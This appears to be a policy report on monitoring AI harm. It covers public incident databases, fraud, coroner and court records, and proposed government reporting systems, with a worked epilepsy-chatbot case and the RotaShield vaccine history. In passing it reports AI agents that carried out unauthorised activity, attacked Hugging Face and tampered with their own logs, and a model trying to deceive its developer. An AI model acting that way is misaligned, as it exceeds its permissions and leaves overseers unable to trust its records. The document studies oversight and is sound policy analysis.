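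The larger limitation for a government that wants to know about harm to the public is what the assessors examine. OpenAI's first assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use, and whether the safeguards there are adequate. Anthropic, for understandable reasons, doesn't give METR access to customer data. Assessors in these positions may be the first outsiders to learn that a model has tried to deceive its developer, but they are unlikely to find out that a hospital's chat tool has recommended the wrong dose, because that evidence is in the hospital's records.

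## What records of AI harm exist that do not come from developers?

Since 2018, academics, volunteers and international officials have been building public databases of AI incidents. Most of the material in these databases comes from the news, so they don't need developers' permission. Governments also hold much larger sets of records, such as fraud complaints and coroners' findings. These must already include cases of harm from AI, but it is hard to tell which ones.

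### The four main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post through a web form, and human editors decide what to do with it. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

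The AIID counts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its rules. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't count if nobody relied on it.

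Editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official findings to the existing record of an event. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a "variant". But editors may treat a campaign of deepfakes (realistic fake video, audio or images) as one incident, so a single record can cover one victim or thousands.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger and mostly automatic record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into "incidents" and "hazards". An incident is an event in which AI led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure,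 a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The second category, hazards, is very broad. In December 2025 an automatic system landed a plane safely in its first use in a real emergency. AIM listed this as a hazard because of the "plausible risk inherent in the AI system's operation", according to the OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025). The number of hazards should therefore not be read as a number of near misses, because it includes at least one success.

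AIM also has more trouble with duplicates. Software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already recorded, and a language model decides whether they match. But AIM collects articles about an event for only four days, so a lawsuit six months later is likely to appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

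The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an independent public resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. The public can propose entries, which curators review. The curators are especially interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies that secrecy helped to cause, according to AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. The repository covers events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, including some that involve algorithms few people would call AI.

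The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AIID's records by type of risk, cause and severity, but adds no incidents of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, uses a language model to do the sorting (*How is AI harming us?*). This makes the records easier to search, but the severity ratings need caution. In a pilot test on ten incidents, two human experts often disagreed about severity, with agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Even if the model's ratings match those of experts, users may still be unsure how severe an incident was.

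| Database | Run by | How an event gets in | What counts | Duplicates | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | Public submissions, checked by editors | Alleged harm or near harm | Editors add new reports to the existing record | 1,460 incidents by mid-year |
| AIM | OECD | Automatic scan of the news | Harm (incidents) and possible harm (hazards) | Software groups similar events, but late articles often create new ones | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-year |
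| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent project | Public submissions, reviewed by curators | Harm, possible harm and controversies | Curators decide | Roughly 1,300 incidents that the AIID lacks |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Copied from the AIID | As in the AIID | As in the AIID | 1,600 incidents |

The AIAAIC figure is an estimate from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged the three original databases in September 2026 and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository together supplied 2,872 of these, and AIM added the other 6,129. AIM had listed over 9,000 incidents a few months earlier, so the merge removed about a third of its entries because they were duplicates, were already in the other databases, fell outside the period or did not describe real harm from AI.

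### How reliance on the news distorts the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter one of these databases. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell others. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Because the losses multiply, moderate differences at each stage can badly mislead anyone who ranks harms by their number of records. In a made-up example, if 80% of one kind of harm gets through each filter but only 50% of another kind does, about 26% of the first kind reaches the database (0.8⁶) and about 1.6% of the second (0.5⁶). If the two harms were equally common, the first would look about 17 times as common.

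Dramatic events with an obvious AI product and an English-speaking victim are the most likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English would probably never appear in the records, because each victim would see only a refused loan, which is not newsworthy on its own.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. The reports came almost entirely from English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial stories. The interests of a few people also affected what was in the database. It had seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and the researchers suspected that this partly reflected the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. The number of articles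 on an incident does not measure public concern either. One frequent submitter reported ending the search for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

The choice of database matters a great deal for some groups of victims. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID. Their examples include fake nude images of schoolgirls in Spain and a US pupil whom police handcuffed after an AI system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Each had a date, a place and an obvious story, which gave newspapers much more to report than a child's gradual dependence on a companion chatbot would. Even among the published cases, the reports on 112 had too little detail for the researchers to say what kind of harm the individual child had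 suffered.

Trends in these databases are as hard to interpret as totals. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the AIID's incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Deepfakes have spread, but they are also easy to recognise and make good stories. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents over time, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, reports could fall while harm continued to grow.

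The AIID can also be slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days between event and report in 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles. AIM processes stories within one to four days, but a journalist has to find the story first.

News reports seldom explain why a system failed, because the evidence is usually in the company's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The AIID entry listed the cause as "distributional bias", which is too vague to help anyone fix it. A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), requires details of how an AI agent failed, which the general databases record only in part or not at all. The AIID has tried to fill such gaps by collecting official responses from developers and deployers. But Richards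 and colleagues found that only five of the 163 reports it had tagged as responses were official statements from the organisations responsible. None explained what the organisation had learned or would do differently.

Despite these faults, the databases contain much that companies do not disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had made to US investors. In half the incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the event nor in its next regular filing. The filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large. In one case of harm to society, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies' own reports were the source for fewer than 2% of the incidents.

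With duplicates removed, the databases can therefore show that a kind of harm exists and the minimum number of times it has happened. A government needs other records to learn about harms that journalists miss.

### Records that governments already hold

Court filings are the most detailed of these records, because a judge can order a company to hand over chat logs that no journalist could obtain. Some filings are also direct evidence of AI misuse. The AIID lists an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained legal errors generated by AI. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for such errors, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. But few victims can afford to sue, and a settlement may end the case before a court has decided what happened. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM.

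Data-protection complaints can help people who suspect that software made a decision about them. EU law lets people ask an organisation whether it decided their case entirely by software, so a complaint can establish that an algorithm was involved. Complaints help less when a human officially made the decision but simply followed the software's advice.

Hospital records could connect an AI tool with what later happened to the patient, but only if the software labeled each note or recommendation it produced with its name and version, and recorded whether a clinician changed the text. The Department of Veterans Affairs lacked such labels for its chat tools, and adding them now would help only with future patients.

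Population surveys reach people who never complained to anyone. So far, many have asked about AI use rather than harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. A survey could just as easily ask whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of the respondent. Surveys work best for common harms. If a harm affects one person in 10,000 each year, a survey of 5,000 people has about a 61% chance of finding no cases. Surveys also miss harms that victims don't know about, such as a biased score in a job application.

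### Finding AI in a fraud complaint

In one case from the AIID records that Richards and colleagues studied, a man posing as a lawyer called two Canadians and used an AI copy of their son's voice to ask for his legal fees. Many victims of online fraud complain to the police or to a central office, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in the United States. By counting the complaints that mention AI, officials learn only how often victims suspected it. A better estimate would take four steps.

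1. Ask what the victim saw or heard. Few people can answer "Did the criminal use AI?", but most can say whether the caller sounded like somebody they knew, and whether that person has since denied making the call.
2. Ask for any voicemail, video or messages, along with the phone number and the account that received the money. These may link the complaint to others.
3. Grade the evidence. A familiar voice and a denial from the real person would make AI "probable". Voice-cloning software on a suspect's computer, with the victim's call among its files, would make it "confirmed". Staff also need an "unknown" option, or they will record missing evidence as a "no".
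4. Investigate a random sample of all complaints, including those with no sign of AI.

The last step matters most because staff can miss many cases when they mark complaints. Suppose an office receives 100,000 complaints and staff mark 5,000 of them as involving AI. Investigators then check a sample from each group and find that AI played a part in 60% of the marked complaints and 4% of the unmarked ones. The best estimate is 3,000 cases among the marked complaints and 3,800 among the unmarked ones, or 6,800 in total. The staff's count was therefore too low, and their marking missed more than half of the estimated cases.

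Even this would miss some cases, because a scam email written by AI may look the same as one written by a person. Investigators can rarely name the model unless they seize the criminal's equipment, and criminals do not report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out from public data whether deepfake scams were becoming more dangerous, and concluded that they could not tell from the evidence.

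### Asking the bereaved

Coroners, who investigate sudden or unexplained deaths in many countries, could provide better evidence on suicide and chatbots than newspapers do. They would first have to ask the family after every suspected suicide whether the person had used a chatbot or companion app in the months before they died, and if so, which one. If coroners asked only when a relative raised the subject, their figures would mostly reflect which families had read about such cases. Relatives often won't know, so someone would also have to check the person's phone and computer.

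The coroner would then need the conversation itself, which may still be on the device. If it isn't, the coroner's request must reach the company before the company deletes the account. The record would then partly depend on a developer again, though the company would be answering an official request about a named person rather than choosing what to disclose.

A trained reader would next record whether the person mentioned suicide to the chatbot, and whether the chatbot encouraged it, ignored it or directed them to help. The fact that someone used a chatbot is weak evidence that it contributed to their death. If 35% of an age group talks to AI about mental health every week, then about 35 of every 100 people in that group who died by suicide would have been talking to AI in this way even if chatbots had no effect. The true figure would probably be higher, because people in distress are more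 likely to look for support.

Finally, the coroner would enter the answers in a standard form that separates the facts about use from any judgement about cause, and send it to a national office. That office could see twelve cases involving a given app in one year, while a single coroner might see one in ten years. The process would be slow, since an inquest can take months or longer, and families would need protection from publicity. But it would cover deaths that never reached the news.

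### Reports from researchers and users

Outside researchers often find a dangerous flaw before it has hurt anyone. The AIID normally files such findings as "issues" rather than incidents, and a researcher who tells the developer has no guarantee that anyone else will hear about it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. A shared coordination service would pass each report to other affected companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on several.

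A regulator could receive copies of these reports, which would give it a warning that no incident database can provide. But the number of reports would be a poor measure of how common harm is, because it would depend on how many researchers were looking and which products they chose.

Ordinary users notice problems that automatic monitoring misses. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were failures in a company's own service, and it would probably be harder for software to detect that a user had followed bad advice at home.

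Users can also share whole conversations, which show outsiders exactly what was said without the developer's help. Full transcripts matter most when harm builds up gradually. Jiao and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to a Character.AI companion, and point out that in such a case there may be no single message that breaks a safety rule. Anyone collecting conversations would have to obtain consent, remove details about other people and check that the text is genuine, preferably by using account exports rather than screenshots. The collection would still over-represent people who blame the chatbot and are willing to let strangers read what they told it.

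A government with little money could start by adding questions to an existing survey and checking a sample of fraud complaints, because both cover people whom journalists overlook. It could use AIM and the AIID straight away to spot new kinds of harm.

| Source | Independence from developers | Coverage | Detail | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID and AIAAIC Repository | High | Mostly newsworthy events, with a bias towards English in the AIID | Low to medium | Often months |
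| AIM | High | Broader, but with many duplicates and loose "hazards" | Low | Days after the news appears |
| Fraud complaints | High | Many victims, if they complain and notice signs of AI | Medium on the fraud, low on the AI model | Weeks to months |
| Court filings | High, though logs come from the company | Few victims | High | Months to years |
| Coroners' findings | Medium, if the company holds the conversation | All investigated deaths, if coroners always ask | High | Months to years |
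| Data-protection complaints | Medium, since the organisation must explain its decision | People who suspect an automated decision | Medium | Months |
| Hospital records | High, if the hospital keeps its own logs | All patients, once the software marks its work | High | Short, once the marks exist |
| Population surveys | High | Broad, but poor for rare or hidden harms | Low | Months |
| Researchers' flaw reports | Medium, unless a regulator receives copies | Products that researchers choose to test | High on the flaw, none on actual harm | Can arrive before any harm |
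| Conversations shared by users | High | A small, self-selected group | Very high | Depends on when the user comes forward |

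## How would a government system for reporting AI harm work?

In a reporting system, the government specifies certain kinds of event in advance, and when one happens, someone must report it or at least has an easy way to do so. The government doesn't have to search for harm itself, as it does when it relies on surveys, court files and news databases.

### Why an event should trigger the report

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four popular ideas for regulating AI in the United States: requiring companies to disclose information, register their models, obtain licenses and undergo audits. All four are hard to carry out because agencies have few AI experts and because developers change their systems constantly, which makes it hard to define which systems a rule covers. The paper recommends addressing the information gap first and suggests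 adverse event reporting, partly because an agency needs little technical capacity to require it.

Gailmard and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that article, argue that a company has less control over the information it discloses when it must report actual events than when it assesses its own risks. In a self-assessment, such as a quarterly filing to investors, the company decides which risks to discuss and how. A chatbot company can truthfully warn every quarter that its product may give inaccurate answers. But if it must report whenever the product contributes to a hospital stay, it has to describe a particular conversation on a particular day, and the regulator can judge the risk for itself.

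A duty to report also makes it riskier for a company to stay silent about harm, because a patient or former employee can show that the company broke the law by not reporting it.

Even under a duty to report, a company keeps some discretion, because someone there has to notice the event, decide that it qualifies and describe it. A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised activity by its agents weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A duty to report would have helped only if someone had recognised that activity as an incident.

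Companies probably have the most room to evade reporting when deciding which incidents qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a study of US state laws on data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

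The event trigger is still an improvement, because people outside the company often witness an event but usually don't see an internal risk assessment. This advantage depends on those witnesses having somewhere to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, suggests that developers could be exempt from compulsory reporting if they test their products sufficiently before release and publish a summary. That would encourage testing, but it would reduce the advantage of the event trigger, because the government would lose the reports that show what the tests had missed.

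### Learning from failures or punishing them

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and concluded that the same system rarely succeeds at both teaching safety lessons and holding companies responsible. Engineers will describe their mistakes freely only if nobody can use the reports against them, but a regulator needs names and evidence to punish a company. A government with both aims may therefore need more than one system.

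Three American proposals differ in how much reporting they would make compulsory. Gailmard and colleagues, at Stanford, propose a narrow duty to report the worst events and a voluntary channel for the rest. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes three channels: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and organisations outside the mandate, and an accessible route for the public, journalists and watchdogs. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary national hub.

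| Design choice | Gailmard and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Robusto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Severe ones are compulsory at first; others are voluntary | Certain incidents, still to be defined, are compulsory; others are voluntary | Incidents, and hazards that could plausibly lead to one |
| Information | More from reporters with technical knowledge | A standard set, with additions for each industry | Few required answers, many optional ones |
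| Reporters | Developers must; others may | Companies must; others may | Anyone may |
| Deadline | No fixed number of days | Prompt, with no fixed number of days | None |
| Recipient | A central office that passes reports to existing agencies | An independent outside body, under common national rules | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator |
| Penalties and protections | Leniency for prompt, honest reports | Possible legal consequences for failing to report | Confidentiality, and protection for whistleblowers |

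A voluntary hub would be the easiest to start, and companies might trust NIST because it cannot fine them. But a company with something serious to hide could decline to report it, so the main problem would remain: the government would still rely on developers to disclose harm.

### Which events, and how much detail

A narrow definition produces fewer and more consistent reports, but it excludes many incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents were similar, a rule limited to major harm would miss more than 99% of them. Dixon and Frase add that a focus on tangible harm leaves out discrimination, which is common and can be just as serious.

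*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system specifically for national security threats. Its first phase defines what counts as an incident and requires developers to write a "national security case" before they deploy an advanced model. Such a case would work better for dangers that people can already describe than for emergent risks, which nobody foresaw when the developer wrote it.

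Starting with severe harm is sensible if the agency can widen the definition without waiting for a new law. Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews, and expiry dates that force legislators to revisit the rules. The agency also needs to decide how to count incidents, such as whether one faulty update that gives 10,000 people bad advice is one incident or 10,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. A workable approach is to create one record for the fault and enter the number of people harmed separately.

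The choice of questions on the form involves a similar compromise. Sidhu and colleagues compared three sets:

- The European Commission's template concentrates on identifying the product and its version. It leaves a full account of the cause to a final report.
- CSET's list, from Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. It includes documents describing how the developer built and tested the model.
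- The OECD's 29 criteria put more weight on how people were using the system, how independently it acted and whether several systems interacted. They also separate direct causes from contributing ones, and cover harm to groups such as children and trade unions.

The longer lists would help an investigator, but few parents could complete them, and a company might need weeks. Sidhu and colleagues suggest reporting in stages and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The questions also need precise wording. For example, the Commission asks when an incident ended but doesn't define "ended", so a company could give the date it repaired the software while its customers were still dealing with the damage.

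In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon call for both structured and unstructured data. Tick-boxes make cases easy to count, but people need free text to describe a harm the form doesn't list.

### Who reports, and how soon

Gailmard and colleagues would require the main developers to report harm, since they understand their systems best. But a developer rarely learns what happened to a patient at a hospital that uses its system. Large deployers in risky settings should therefore have to report too, even though this would produce some duplicate reports.

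Complaints to the companies are not a dependable substitute for a public channel. Sidhu and colleagues checked the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found an explicit reporting channel in only six. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could file reports too, because the companies running them may not see their effects. That might help with ordinary failures, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with their own logs, so nobody should rely on an agent's report alone.

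A short deadline brings warnings sooner, but before anyone has established the facts. Wei and Heim suggest a brief first notice for severe incidents, followed by details as the company investigates. It is harder to decide when the deadline should start running. Under a US law on cyber attacks, companies must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident. The same rule would have given OpenAI until 15 August at the latest to report the Medicare breach, 26 days before it did. But it would not have made OpenAI notice the breach any sooner, and a company that avoids looking for incidents might never have to report them. A rule could instead count from the day the company should have known, for instance when it received a credible complaint.

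### Lawsuits, penalties and confidentiality

Companies reasonably fear that a report will become evidence against them. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that expect lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

The law could keep a company's report out of court but leave the underlying evidence, such as chat logs, available to anyone who sues. This would be a better compromise than complete immunity, which would be unfair to victims. The regulator could also waive fines for prompt and honest reports, as Gailmard and colleagues propose, unless the company had been wilfully negligent.

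Penalties for silence have to be large because many incidents never come out. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and that there is a 20% chance of the incident becoming public anyway. If it does, the company pays the same $5 million plus a fine *F*. Silence is more expensive than reporting only if

0.2 × ($5 million + *F*) > $5 million

so the fine must exceed $20 million. If a public reporting channel raises the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $5 million is enough. Reports from the public would therefore make companies' reports more reliable, even if many of them were poor.

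Keeping reports confidential protects trade secrets and sources but prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's work. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed allow some public access to data, though often only to summaries or anonymised reports. Employees need stronger protection than companies do. Robusto would let them reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and would protect them from retaliation by current and former employers.

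### One report from start to finish

In this invented case, the United States has opened a national intake office for AI incidents. A mother in Ohio reports that a companion chatbot told her 15-year-old son that he no longer needed his epilepsy tablets. He stopped taking them, had a seizure and broke his wrist.

**Intake.** The mother only has to say what happened, roughly when, and which app her son used. She marks the date of the conversation as "estimated" and the underlying model as "unknown". Staff ask her to download the conversation before anyone deletes the account, and to send the hospital's letter if her son agrees. If the app has no download function, staff need the company's help to get the conversation, even at this stage.

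**Removal of duplicates.** The office has received 60 reports about this app in six months, including hers. Of these, 25 arrived on one afternoon in almost identical words. Another five describe events that someone else had already reported. That leaves 30 separate events, six of which involve advice about prescribed medicine. Staff link the six because they may have a common cause, but keep them as separate events.

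The 25 identical reports might come from a competitor, people with a grudge, or a parents' group that shared a template. Staff therefore contact a sample of the senders and ask for their conversations. Until staff have some evidence, they keep the reports on file but leave them out of the published count. AI makes convincing false complaints easy to write, so the office should never decide what to investigate based on the number of complaints alone. The mother's conversation and hospital letter are stronger evidence than a large number of copied messages.

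**Triage.** Staff decide which cases to deal with first. They put this one near the top because a child was injured and the app may still be giving the same advice. Many other reports will be about wrong trivia answers or unwanted subscriptions.

Weak reports could overwhelm the office. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), the AI Incident Database had built up a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria within two years of its public launch. But reading weak reports takes less staff time than investigating strong ones. If the office receives 100,000 reports a year and spends 15 minutes on each, it needs about 15 full-time staff. If it then investigates one report in 100, at 100 hours each, it needs about 61 more. Software could sort the reports, provided that people check a random sample of those it rejects.

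The full cost could be far higher. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cyber security agency would need billions of dollars over ten years to run its compulsory reporting system. They think the benefits would probably far exceed the cost, but an AI office with a small budget would have to start with a narrow set of harms.

**Referral.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has expertise in epilepsy medicine, but a companion app may not count as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with unfair and deceptive products and has already studied companion chatbots. The office therefore sends the case to the FTC and copies in the FDA. It asks for a decision within 30 days because the report could otherwise sit in another backlog.

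The FTC asks the app company for the conversation, the company's instructions to the model, the exact model version and any similar complaints. If the company refuses, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, and ask a federal court to enforce it. A voluntary hub at NIST could only repeat the request. If the app runs on another company's model, the FTC also needs records from that developer.

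Investigators should not collect more private conversations than they need. They can read the son's conversations if the family consents. For other users, they can first ask the company how often the app advised someone to stop taking a medicine. Removing names from logs is not enough protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has tried to anonymise.

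**Investigation.** Investigators can confirm from the logs what the chatbot wrote, but not why it wrote it. They run the same conversation 1,000 times on the version the boy used and get similar advice 30 times. In the same test on the previous version, they get it twice. This suggests that the latest update is responsible, so they ask the company's engineers what changed. Separately, they ask the boy and his doctor whether the advice caused him to stop his tablets.

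The FTC and the office publish the product's name and version, the type of injury, the strength of the evidence and what the company changed. They leave out the boy's name, town and exact age. The company gets two weeks to correct factual errors but cannot block publication.

| Stage | What staff may need from the company | What could replace its cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A copy of the conversation | A legal right for users to obtain their own data |
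| Removal of duplicates | Details of similar complaints | A duty to report them |
| Triage | The number of people using the affected version | A power to demand usage figures |
| Referral | Nothing | Not needed |
| Demand for logs | Conversations, instructions and version records | A duty to keep records, and a demand that a court can enforce |
| Investigation | The old version and interviews with engineers | A duty to keep old versions, and compulsory testimony |
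| Publication | Corrections of fact | A power to publish without the company's consent |

The FTC can already demand documents and testimony when it investigates a possible breach of consumer law. But it cannot obtain a conversation that the company has already deleted, so the duties to keep records and old versions matter just as much as the power to demand them. To limit the threat to privacy, a company could keep technical records for every conversation and preserve the full text only after a complaint.

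### The case for an independent investigator

For the most significant incidents, Dixon and Frase want a permanent independent board that would find the root cause and recommend changes. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but can't force anyone to follow its advice. Staff at a company may speak more openly to investigators who have no power to fine it. A separate board can also criticise the regulator. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes have reason not to seek out incident reports, which may reflect badly on them.

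The board would need to choose its own cases and decide how far back to look. After the Hugging Face incident, an official board with the power to demand evidence could have looked into the warning signs from May, which OpenAI had left outside METR and Redwood's remit.

Such a board would also need evidence that survives the incident. Dixon and Frase suggest an equivalent of a flight recorder, which would automatically save technical data about the model and what was happening around the AI system. They accept that companies will worry about trade secrets and security. The recorder could also hold a lot of personal information, so access would need strict limits.

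Most reports would not need an investigation board. For example, the FTC could handle the epilepsy case alone, unless several companies' products had the same fault.

### A new central body or the existing agencies?

Guha and colleagues argue against a single AI "superregulator". At least eight US agencies already have powers that cover AI. A new agency would have to divide the work with them, might take their few technical experts, and would know less than they do about medicine, employment or banking. Gailmard and colleagues would therefore send reports about AI in medical devices and aircraft through those industries' existing reporting systems, with cross-references when a case concerns several agencies.

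Using existing agencies is cheaper, but it can fragment reporting. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents across 22 agencies, some of which duplicate one another. Dixon and Frase expect separate systems for reporting AI incidents to produce records that nobody can combine, and to miss incidents that fall between regulators.

The two approaches are compatible. A small central office could receive every report and set a minimum list of questions, while the existing agencies kept their powers and added questions of their own. A company would file once, and a parent wouldn't have to work out which agency regulates chatbots. Agencies that already run good reporting systems could keep them and send copies of the reports to the central office.

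The central office would still need some powers of its own for cases that no agency accepts. In the epilepsy case, the FDA might decide that the app was not a medical device, and the FTC might find no sign that the company had broken consumer law. If the office could not then demand the logs itself, the only evidence would be whatever the mother had saved.

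## What has incident reporting achieved in medicine, aviation and self-driving cars?

The United States has collected reports of harm from medicines, aircraft and other risky products for decades, and from self-driving cars since 2021. One of the clearest successes involved a vaccine that was on the market for less than 14 months.

### The RotaShield vaccine

RotaShield was the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998. In earlier trials of rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, an obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect and government advisers asked for monitoring.

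Much of that monitoring relied on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Manufacturers must report any adverse event they hear about, and doctors and parents may report too. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bulletin *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*.

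The reports were worrying even though they included fewer cases than expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the normal rate of the condition, 14 to 16 infants would have developed it within a week of a dose by chance. The reports included only 12 such infants, but the CDC knew that VAERS misses many cases, so the true number could be much higher. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants in the reports fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after their first dose.

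The CDC therefore looked at hospital cases, which did not depend on anyone's decision to report. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that of unvaccinated infants, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five of 18 infants with the condition had received the vaccine, all within the previous two weeks. Neither result was conclusive. The CDC still advised doctors in July to postpone vaccination, partly because the rotavirus season was at least four months away in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm.

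Controlled studies then confirmed and measured the risk. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, found that the rate of intussusception was 29.4 times as high as normal 3 to 14 days after a first dose. They estimated that a national programme would cause one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The CDC's summary, *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, gives one or two extra cases per 10,000. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

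These figures also show how much VAERS had missed. A full course was three doses, so at least 500,000 infants received the 1.5 million doses. At one extra case per 10,000 infants, the vaccine would have caused about 50 cases, on top of those that happened by chance, but VAERS had received only 15 reports in total. The reports were a poor measure of the risk, but they still worked as a warning because the CDC knew roughly how many doses doctors had given, knew the normal rate of the condition and could check hospital records.

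Withdrawing RotaShield also did harm. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but an estimated 600,000 worldwide, and according to the review *Rotavirus Vaccines*, another eight years of research passed before new vaccines were licensed. A country with many rotavirus deaths could reasonably have accepted RotaShield's risk.

### How many drug reactions go unreported?

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that looked for harmful drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, which summarises the review, gives the range for the middle half of the estimates as 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was 85%.

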